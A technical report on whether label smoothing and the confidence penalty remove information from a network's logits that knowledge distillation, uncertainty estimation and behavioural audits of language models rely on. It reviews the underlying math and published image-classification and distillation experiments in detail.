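# Do Output Regularizers Erase Information That Distillation and Auditing Need?

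## What is an output regularizer, and who uses a model's logits afterwards?

An output regularizer is a training rule that acts on the probabilities a neural network gives to its possible answers. It is meant to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples well but new ones badly. Most other remedies act on the network's weights or internal activations. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) used the term for two methods, label smoothing and the confidence penalty. Both keep a network from putting nearly all of its probability on a single answer.

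Developers use these methods mainly because they make models somewhat more accurate. But after training, engineers train smaller models to copy a model's probabilities, people who deploy the model read them as a measure of its uncertainty, and auditors search them for signs of rare or altered behaviour. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) reported in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing "erased" information from image classifiers that smaller models would otherwise have learned. Language models now have their own forms of output regularization, and people use their probabilities for the same purposes.

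### Logits, probabilities and temperature

A classifier's last step is to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each of its K possible classes. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and repeats the calculation for each token it writes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and T is the temperature, normally 1. For example, a network with three classes might give a photograph of a BMW logits of 5 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and −1 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and at T = 3 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

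Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes share it equally. For the BMW photograph it rises from 0.21 at T = 1 to 0.83 at T = 3, against a maximum of 1.10 (with natural logarithms). Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising a classifier's temperature always raises the entropy and never changes the order of the classes. They also show that temperature scaling works equally well on log-probabilities and logits, which is convenient because commercial services return log-probabilities, if they return either. Their proof covers one prediction at a time. The entropy over whole texts can fall as the temperature rises, because a higher temperature may shift probability to a first token whose continuations are nearly certain.

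Cross-entropy, H(q, p) = −Σ qₖ log pₖ, measures how badly the network's probabilities p fit the training target q. An ordinary label puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log of the correct class's probability. It is about 0.05 for the BMW and would reach zero only if that probability were exactly 1, which finite logits can't produce. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest.

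### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, proposed label smoothing to stop that widening. They changed the target:

target = (1 − α) × correct label + α/K

With α = 0.1 and three classes, the BMW gets 0.933 and the other two get 0.033 each.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 | Ordinary label | Smoothed label |
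|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.933 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Carrot | −1 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.033 |

The cross-entropy now has a minimum that the network can reach, where the correct logit is 3.33 above each of the others. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Szegedy and colleagues used α = 0.1, and the error rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

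The table shows the side effect. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target, so training lowers a logit whose probability is above its target and raises one whose probability is below. The truck has a probability of 0.047 and the carrot 0.002, and both have a target of 0.033. Label smoothing therefore pushes the truck's logit down and the carrot's up, although a BMW has more in common with a truck than with a carrot.

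The confidence penalty leaves the label alone and rewards entropy directly. Its training loss is −log p(correct) − βH(p), where β sets the strength. This also spreads probability over the wrong answers, but it scales each push by the probability the network already gives that answer. For the BMW photograph the entropy term raises the truck's logit about ten times as hard as the carrot's. (On a single photograph taken alone, both methods would still end with truck and carrot equal.)

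Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ), measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. Let u be the uniform distribution. Up to constants and weights, label smoothing adds KL(u‖p) to the ordinary cross-entropy, and the confidence penalty adds KL(p‖u). *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) compares the two and attributes their difference to the weighting, since the confidence penalty weights by the predicted distribution. In the example, KL(u‖p) is 1.95 and KL(p‖u) is 0.89. If the carrot's probability approached zero, KL(u‖p) would grow without limit, but KL(p‖u) can never exceed log 3. The label-smoothing equation in Pereyra and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before the KL term, but the derivation by Szegedy and colleagues gives a plus.

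Pereyra and colleagues tested label smoothing and the confidence penalty on image recognition, translation, speech and a small language model. On the language model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) fell from 78.4 to 76.6 with label smoothing and to 74.7 with the confidence penalty.

Developers of today's large language models mostly apply output regularization after pretraining, during which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The pretrained model is called a base model. Developers turn it into an aligned model through instruction tuning, which uses example answers, and then through preference or reinforcement learning, which favours answers that score well. Preference training often includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model. Direct preference optimization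 (DPO) builds a similar constraint into training on pairs of answers. These constraints pull the model towards the reference model's distribution instead of the uniform one.

### How a wrong answer can teach

Knowledge distillation means training a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher's full distribution, its soft labels, takes the place of the ordinary label or stands beside it. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made popular, the training loss is

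(1 − λ) × H(y, s) + λT² × H(t(T), s(T))

where y is the correct label, s the student's distribution, t the teacher's, and λ the weight on the teacher. The factor T² is there because the gradients from soft labels shrink as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low weight on the correct label. For language models, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, average the KL divergence between teacher and student over all token positions. This comes to the same thing for the student, since KL divergence and cross-entropy differ only by the teacher's own entropy.

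The label "BMW" gives only the photograph's class. The teacher's distribution also shows that the teacher considers "garbage truck" about twenty times more likely than "carrot". Hinton and colleagues, who use the BMW and garbage truck as an example, also describe two handwritten 2s. A teacher might give one of them a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give the other the reverse, so the soft labels show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Probabilities this small hardly affect the cross-entropy at a temperature of T = 1, but a higher temperature enlarges them enough to affect it.

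On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained in the usual way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias against answering "3" was too strong. After they adjusted that bias, it misclassified 14. They chose the adjustment using the test set itself, so this result is slightly optimistic. Even so, nearly everything the student learned about the shape of a 3 came from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

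### What each later use needs

Distillation from logits therefore depends on the relative probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers for each input. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most recent distillation of language models instead trains the student on text that the teacher has generated. Logits are still used at the largest scale, however. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes merging more than ten specialist models into one by matching their complete output distributions. The specialists had all gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so these teachers were aligned models in the sense above.

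Using the full distribution helped moderately in the one direct comparison at hand. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compares matching the teacher over the whole vocabulary with using only the probability of the token the student produced. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, the full distribution scored 84.1% against 82.1% on one set and 60.0% against 57.3% on the other. The full distribution also takes a great deal of memory, so *Let the Data Decide* (2026) stored only the teacher's k largest logits at each position. Storage limits can therefore remove the tail of a distribution whether or not a regularizer was used.

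Uncertainty estimation needs something simpler from the logits, a confidence score that is related to correctness. The score can be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of images and should be right on 80% of them. The score can also rank answers, which requires only that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

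A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and vice versa. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but its confidence is far too high if it is often wrong. Selective classification, which means answering only when confidence passes a threshold, depends on the ranking.

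A behavioural audit tests what a model does or might do, including rare or hidden behaviour. Of the uses of logits, it depends most on fine detail, including accurate small probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a test set holds hundreds or thousands of prompts while a deployed model handles billions a day, so a failure can be absent from every test and still occur in use. An auditor with access to log-probabilities can compute the chance of a specific harmful answer in a single pass through the model, without having to sample that answer. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the largest such probabilities in a sample of 900 prompts, and in 86% of their forecasts about misuse they predicted the worst case among 90,000 prompts to within a factor of ten. Counting failures in random tests cannot do this because, as *Estimating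 the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, the count is almost always zero for anything much rarer than one in the number of samples, so probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ cannot be told apart.

Auditors also need small differences between models, to notice when a provider has quietly changed what it serves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log-probabilities over time. This can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices they assume, against $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the generated text. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities, and those give just the top 5 to 20 tokens. An outside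 auditor can therefore follow changes among likely tokens but will seldom see the rare ones.

### Three meanings of "erase"

A *recoverable change* is one that a known transformation can undo. If a developer divides the BMW network's logits by 3, the carrot's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.090 and the network looks much less certain. Multiplying the new logits by 3 restores the original distribution exactly. Someone who doesn't know the factor can still get reasonable calibration by fitting a temperature on a small set of labelled examples, though the fitted temperature may not be the original one.

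A *loss from the logits* is different because no transformation of the outputs can repair it. For example, a network might give identical outputs (0.933, 0.033 and 0.033) for photographs of two BMWs, one a boxy people carrier and the other a low coupé, even though its inner layers respond to them differently. Any function of those outputs would give the same result for both cars, but a probe, a small classifier that reads the inner activations, could still tell them apart. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with an ordering by information, from the hidden states through the token probabilities to the meanings of the answers. In one of its illustrations, a small language model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all gave the same wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

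The architecture determines where detail can be lost. An image classifier's last hidden layer usually has more dimensions than there are classes, so the final step to the logits can itself discard information. Müller and colleagues note that the reverse is true of their translation model, which has roughly 30,000 tokens and 512 dimensions. In such a model, the full set of logits ordinarily determines the last hidden state, apart from its scale, so any detail missing from the logits must have been lost before the final step.

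After a *loss from the whole network*, no layer holds the information, so a probe cannot recover it. Suppose training had zeroed every first-layer weight that responds to colour rather than brightness. A red BMW and an equally bright green one would then produce the same activations in every layer. Restoring the distinction would require an older copy of the network or new training on colour photographs.

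Distillation and outside audits depend on the logits, so the second kind of damage is as bad for them as the third. A developer with access to the hidden states has more options. The questions are which of the three kinds an output regularizer causes, and whether distillation, uncertainty estimates or audits need the information that disappears. The report covers image classifiers first and then aligned language models, where alignment training itself may account for much of the change.

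## How does label smoothing remove information from a classifier's logits?

Label smoothing gives every training image of a class the same target, which assigns the same probability to every wrong class. A network that fitted these targets exactly would produce the same logit gaps for every image of a class. Müller and colleagues use this to explain why information is lost. They and most researchers who followed up on the idea studied image classifiers, so the findings below apply to those.

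### A fixed gap between right and wrong logits

With K = 10 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the nine wrong ones. For the softmax to give one class 91 times the probability of another, its logit must be higher by ln 91, about 4.5. For any K and α, the gap that fits the target exactly is

gap = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

The gap grows without limit as α approaches zero, where the labels become ordinary labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, it is about 9.1. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares this prediction with two trained networks, one with smoothing and one without. For each validation image, it subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest logit. In the smoothed network, these gaps centred on the predicted value and had fewer extremes. But the loss of information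 depends on whether the other 999 logits were equal, which their average cannot show.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, explain why training with label smoothing pushes the wrong logits towards equality. Suppose a network with ten classes is shown a photograph of a car and gives "car" a probability of 0.91, leaving 0.09 for the other nine classes. The ordinary cross-entropy is −ln 0.91, or 0.094, however the network divides the 0.09. The smoothed cross-entropy is 0.500 if each wrong class gets 0.01, and 0.540 if "truck" gets 0.05 and the other eight get 0.005 each. An equal split always gives the lowest smoothed loss because the logarithm is concave (Jensen's inequality). The loss is therefore slightly higher when the network's output shows that a car looks like a truck, and further training reduces this excess.

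If the network reached the minimum of the label-smoothing loss, its logits would lose two kinds of detail that distillation can use: the average similarity between classes and the differences between examples of the same class.

### Poodles and a tench

Müller and colleagues also describe the effect geometrically. The final layer of a classifier holds one weight vector wₖ for each class, which they call a template. The logit of class k is the dot product of wₖ with x, the activations of the penultimate layer (the last layer before the logits). The squared distance between the two is

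‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·wₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it does not affect the probabilities, and ‖wₖ‖² usually varies little between classes. A higher logit therefore means a shorter distance to the template. In the ten-class example, a gap of 4.5 between two logits corresponds to a difference of about 9 in squared distance. Label smoothing pulls each example close to the template of its own class and keeps it equally far from the other templates. If this happens for every class, the templates end up equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

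To test this in practice, they took three classes at a time, found the plane through the three templates and projected the activations onto it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used airplanes, automobiles and birds. Training with ordinary labels gave broad clusters, while training with α = 0.1 gave tight ones at the corners of a regular triangle. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy (86.8% and 86.7%), so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

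The most informative plots by Müller and colleagues show three ImageNet classes: toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a freshwater fish. With ordinary labels, the two kinds of poodle formed neighbouring round clouds, with a continuous range between the poodles and the fish, so an observer could measure "how much a poodle is a particular tench". With label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench template, and Müller and colleagues describe that measure as "virtually erased". The poodles could still differ in their position along the arc, though the network had trouble separating the two breeds even on its training images. Smoothing thus removed information about how much each poodle resembled an unrelated class, but preserved some variation between two easily confused classes.

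Losing a poodle's resemblance to a fish could matter for distillation. In the experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the student that learned the shape of a 3 without seeing one relied on equally faint resemblances. But the pictures are only illustrations, because each shows one plane through three templates, out of as many as 1,000, and the researchers chose the classes.

### How much information is left?

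Müller and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a network's input and its logits, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They used 300 airplane and 300 dog images from the CIFAR-10 training set, and estimated how much the difference between the network's "airplane" and "dog" logits reveals about which image it was given.

A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so they introduced randomness by cropping and flipping the images. For each image, they averaged the logit difference over five altered copies. They then modeled that image's logit differences as a Gaussian distribution around the average, with the same variance for all 600 images. The estimate is high if the input image can be identified from the logit difference, and its maximum is ln 600, about 6.4. If every airplane gave one value and every dog another, only the class could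 be identified, and the estimate would be ln 2, about 0.69, which is one bit.

The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell slowly. It fell further in the network with label smoothing, where it stayed slightly above ln 2 late in training. The class alone accounts for ln 2 when a network classifies its training images almost perfectly, so that logit difference retained little other information.

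This estimate is rough. Its biggest weakness is that it covers only one difference between two logits, while most of what a student might learn about an airplane (such as how much it resembles a bird or a ship) lies in the other eight. The Gaussian shape, the shared variance and the five copies per image are also approximations. Because the method compares differences between images with the noise from cropping and flipping, it gives almost no weight to a small but consistent difference. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor would not change the estimate, because the noise would shrink too. Uniform shrinkage, which changing the temperature could correct, therefore can't explain the fall.

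Kudo (2025) gives later theoretical support for the idea of compression. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* proves that label smoothing can reach the best possible trade-off between discarding information about the input and keeping information about the label, assuming a sufficiently flexible network and no image with two different labels. However, Kudo measures the information in one class drawn at random from the network's output distribution. With ten equally common classes, this is ln 10, or 2.30, for a perfect fit to ordinary labels and 1.80 for a perfect fit with α = 0.1. The whole distribution identifies the class with certainty in both cases, so the drop reflects a noisier draw and does not show whether information about resemblances was lost.

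Kudo also ran tests on images that several people had labelled, sometimes differently. Uniform smoothing no longer gave the best trade-off on these images, probably because it ignores which classes resemble each other.

### Neural collapse also happens without smoothing

Training with ordinary labels also makes a network's outputs for a class more alike if it continues long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue to train after they classify every training example correctly. The penultimate activations of each class converge on their average. The class averages move towards equal distances from each other, and the templates line up with them. Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse. Like label smoothing, it removes detail about how examples within a class differ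 and which classes are similar.

Theory suggests that training with and without label smoothing would lead to the same kind of fully collapsed state if it reached the optimum. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, analyse a simplified model in which the penultimate activations of each training example can take any value. In this model, a fully collapsed state minimises ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing and several other losses. They conclude that these losses differ in practice because training stops before the optimum, though they tested this on accuracy and not on transfer to other tasks. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, reach a similar result for a more realistic model that allows only non-negative activations.

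Guo and colleagues solve the simplified model exactly and show how similar the smoothed and ordinary cases are. The gap between logits depends on α plus a term for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so weight decay acts like some extra smoothing. With ordinary labels α is zero, but the weight-decay term remains, so the gap is finite and the wrong logits are all equal. A teacher that reached this optimum on ordinary labels would therefore give a student no information about the training images beyond their classes. Real teachers do provide more information because they don't reach the optimum.

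Label smoothing gets a network closer to that point, and sooner. Guo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and STL-10 for 800 epochs, or passes through the data, using either ordinary labels or label smoothing with α = 0.05. The networks collapsed under both, but those with label smoothing did so faster and ended with less within-class variation and more evenly spaced classes. Even when two networks had the same within-class variation, the smoothed one had more even spacing. Very small and very large values of α produced less collapse, but values from 0.02 to 0.8 gave broadly similar results. These were long runs without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which favours collapse. In an ordinary, shorter run, the difference in speed probably matters more than the difference in final state.

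"Collapse" can also overstate how much of the remaining detail is lost. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels alone. Its penultimate activations formed five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. They split each of the five clusters with an automatic grouping method and trained a linear classifier on the result. It identified the ten original classes in test images with 93% accuracy, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

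So within-class variation can be very small and still hold useful structure, and the usual measures of collapse and the mutual-information estimate would both miss most of it. But Yang and colleagues examined the penultimate layer of networks trained without label smoothing. A network with five outputs has only four independent logit gaps, so the airplanes and dogs in their experiment could be easy to separate in the penultimate layer but much harder in the logits.

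Collapse is also weaker on new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, observed it on training data but not on test data. Müller and colleagues' pictures show a similar pattern, with a cluster that was tight for training images spreading towards the centre for validation images. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse does extend to new images and even to new classes. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Galanti and colleagues show that variation on new images becomes small when there are enough training examples per class, while Hui and colleagues fix the number of examples and ask what happens as training continues. A teacher's outputs may therefore hold more detail on new images than on its training images, which are the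 ones usually used to train students.

### Which layers lose the detail?

If smoothing removes detail from the penultimate layer, then that layer should become less useful for telling apart things the network never had to distinguish. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this on ImageNet with nine training losses and eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

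R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where a value of 1 would mean that all examples of a class coincide. Label smoothing raised R² from 0.349 to 0.420 and ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. All the alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy increased class separation, several of them by much more than label smoothing. A penalty on the size of the logits, for example, gave 0.601.

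They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its penultimate activations to classify images from other datasets. For comparison, they also fine-tuned every layer of the networks on the same datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of their eight datasets.

| New task | Frozen, ordinary labels | Frozen, label smoothing | Fine-tuned, ordinary labels | Fine-tuned, label smoothing |
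|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 60.3 | 54.8 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Food | 74.6 | 72.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Bird species | 55.4 | 53.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Scenes | 62.0 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 |

The frozen networks trained with label smoothing did worse on every task in the table except cat and dog breeds. The largest drop was on car models, which differ in details that ImageNet's classes mostly don't capture. Of the 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so the network had already learned to separate them. Across the losses, more class separation went with worse transfer (a rank correlation of −0.93). The cat and dog result fits Galanti and colleagues' more favourable view of collapse. They consider new classes drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, with few labelled examples, where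 tight clusters help.

A later experiment agrees with the direction of these results and suggests an additional cause. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on ImageNet and found that smoothing cut the average within-class distance from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images. The shrinkage extends to new images, even if full collapse does not. They also rewrote the smoothing term as α times the difference between the correct logit and the average logit. When the network misclassifies a training image, this term still pushes the correct logit down, further below the incorrect logit that exceeded it. They proposed penalizing the largest logit instead, whichever class it belongs to, and this kept the within-class distance at 0.293.

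Mistakes on training images thus seem to account for part of the shrinkage. They cannot account for all of it, because smoothed networks also collapse when they make no training errors, and the term that amplifies errors is then zero. The size of the effect on transfer is also uncertain. With label smoothing, the accuracy of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4% to 74.6% in the *MaxSup* experiment, but Kornblith and colleagues found a drop from only 92.4% to 91.6%. The different baselines suggest that the groups trained their classifiers differently.

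The fine-tuned networks in the table show almost no difference between ordinary labels and label smoothing, which suggests that the earlier layers were largely intact. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by comparing hidden layers using centered kernel alignment, which is high when two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations through most of their depth, with consistent differences only in the last third, from about the thirteenth block of layers. The same pattern appeared in a second architecture, though the networks and datasets were only moderately sized.

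Kudo's experiments show that label smoothing can remove a great deal of information from the penultimate layer, before the network computes its logits. Kudo pasted irrelevant handwritten digits over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to classify the photographs. A probe on the penultimate layer was significantly worse at identifying the digits in networks trained with label smoothing.

Label smoothing in image classifiers mostly removes information from the logits, and the loss begins a few layers before them. The evidence that the information is not lost from the whole network is good but indirect. Centered kernel alignment gives most weight to the largest patterns of variation, so two layers can score as similar even if one lacks some fine detail. Fine-tuning supplies new labels, from which a network could relearn what it had lost. Hui and colleagues also report preliminary signs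 of collapse in earlier layers. A more direct test would be to train probes on the early layers of smoothed and unsmoothed networks to predict, for instance, how much each car looks like a truck.

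## Does a label-smoothed teacher produce worse students?

A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it cannot learn detail that label smoothing has removed from the logits. It may still be just as accurate if the lost detail matters little for the test or smoothing improves the teacher in some other way. In experiments on small image datasets, teachers trained with label smoothing have produced worse students than teachers trained on ordinary labels. But on ImageNet, bird photographs and translation, label-smoothed teachers have produced equal or slightly better students, as long as the distillation temperature was low.

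### Better teachers with worse students

Müller and colleagues noticed the problem while trying to replicate Hinton and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. In the original version, the teacher was trained with dropout, a regularizer that randomly switches off units during training. The teacher had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. When Müller and colleagues replaced dropout with label smoothing at α = 0.1, the teacher trained faster and its error fell to 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%.

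On 10,000 test images, that is 8 fewer mistakes for the teacher and 17 more for the student. These differences are small, and the paper gives only one figure for each network. The experiment also changed both label smoothing and dropout, so the lack of dropout may account for part of the difference. The smoothed teacher still helped a great deal. Hinton and colleagues' small network made 146 errors without a teacher, so if the two sets of runs are comparable, the smoothed teacher provided about three quarters of the benefit of the unsmoothed one.

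Müller and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 has better controls. The teacher was a ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers, and the student was an AlexNet, an older and simpler design. The students learned from the teacher's outputs alone, without the ordinary labels, and each setting had five runs. Soft targets can help a student whatever they contain, so the researchers placed all the targets on one scale of softness:

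γ = (average probability on the wrong classes) × K/(K − 1)

For label smoothing, γ equals α. They softened the ordinary teacher's outputs by raising the temperature from 1 to 16. For the smoothed teachers, they kept the temperature at 1 and raised α from 0.15 to 0.75. They also trained students with label smoothing and no teacher. Training a teacher is worthwhile only if the distilled students outperform these students.

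Every student of the ordinary teacher beat the students trained with label smoothing alone. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than label smoothing alone, and sometimes worse, even though smoothing made the teachers themselves more accurate up to α = 0.6. The erasure account predicts this result, because if a teacher's outputs contain only the class and a fixed amount of softness, learning from them is just label smoothing with more computation.

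### Separating similar classes

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, accept that smoothing erases information but dispute that the student needs it. A classifier rarely confuses a poodle with a tench, so it loses little accuracy if it cannot tell how much each poodle resembles a tench. Toy poodles and miniature poodles are much harder to separate. In the paper's plots of a network trained on ImageNet, smoothing tightened the cluster for each of these breeds and moved the two centres further apart. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue that this makes difficult classes easier for a student to learn, and that this benefit outweighs the loss of information.

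To measure erasure, they defined the within-class variance of the teacher's probabilities:

V = (1/K) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_i ‖p_{i,c} − p̄_c‖²

Here n_c is the number of images in class c, p_{i,c} is the output for image i of that class, and p̄_c is the class average. With smoothing, V fell from 0.3217 to 0.3106 for a ResNet-50 and barely changed for a ResNet-18 (0.3359 to 0.3358). CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, had a larger effect, lowering V from 0.3222 to 0.2999 in a ResNet-50 with a long training schedule and ordinary labels.

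V is a poor measure of what a student loses, so a 3% fall in V does not show that the loss is mild. The code that Shen and colleagues publish does not follow the formula. It computes the standard deviation of the correct class's probability over the 50 validation images of each class, then averages over classes. The result does not measure how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, which carries the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. It also covers validation images, while students usually learn from the teacher's outputs on training images. A temperature change would alter the result even though it destroys no information. Smoothing lowers the highest probabilities from nearly 1 to about 0.9, which by itself tends to reduce the spread.

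Shen and colleagues also averaged the outputs for each class and found that the relations between classes survived smoothing. This is better evidence, since a student can use those averages. But averaging hides the differences between examples of the same class, such as which 2s look like 3s.

Their strongest evidence is the students' accuracy. The students again learned from the teacher's outputs alone, at T = 1. The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 species with only about 30 training images of each.

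| Network | ImageNet, ordinary teacher | ImageNet, smoothed teacher | Birds, ordinary teacher | Birds, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 76.1 | 76.1 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-18 student | 71.4 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 student | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.4 |

The smoothed teacher produced the better student in every case. On the bird images it was also the more accurate teacher by 1.6 points, which may account for the students' gains of 1.3 and 1.4 points. On ImageNet the two teachers were almost equally accurate, so teacher accuracy is less likely to explain the students' gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points. These gains are small but well outside the variation between runs.

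Shen and colleagues conclude that a student's accuracy depends mainly on its teacher's accuracy, however the teacher was trained. On iNaturalist 2019, a set of wildlife photographs with very uneven class sizes, smoothing reduced a ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy from 73.7% to 72.9%, and its ResNet-50 student fell from 74.1% to 72.8%. But the rule fails on smaller datasets, both in Müller and colleagues' experiments on digits and CIFAR-10 and in the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021). On CIFAR-100, the smoothed teacher was almost a point more accurate than the ordinary one (76.6% against 75.6%), but its students were worse than the ordinary teacher's at all three temperatures tested.

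### Temperature as the explanation

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, propose that both sides are right, but at different temperatures. They accept that smoothing erases information and that it separates similar classes, and they show in plots that the student inherits the wider separation at T = 1. They argue that the student loses this separation at higher temperatures through what they call systematic diffusion.

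The argument starts from the fact that label smoothing erases only some of the information. When shown standard poodles from ImageNet, a ResNet-50 teacher trained with label smoothing gave "miniature poodle" on average at least 100 times the probability of each of 976 other classes. Raising the temperature brings the probability of "miniature poodle" closer to that of "standard poodle". Training on these targets then moves the student's representation of standard poodles towards that of miniature poodles, which narrows the gap that smoothing had opened between the two breeds.

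To test this, they located the centre of each class in the student's penultimate layer and measured its distance to the centres of four similar and 20 dissimilar classes, as a share of the total. They compared students of the smoothed teacher at T = 1 and T = 3. For ten classes of dogs and snakes, the relative distance to similar classes on the training images fell from T = 1 to T = 3, and the relative distance to dissimilar classes rose. In the ResNet-18 student, the distance to similar classes fell by between 0.4% and 2.8%. The direction is consistent, but the changes are small compared with the five-point drop in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

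The table gives the students' results. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better). The others are accuracies in percent.

| Task and student | Teacher | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| | Smoothed | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
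| | Smoothed | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 73.6 |
| | Smoothed | 80.9 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 67.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 82.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| | Smoothed | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 |
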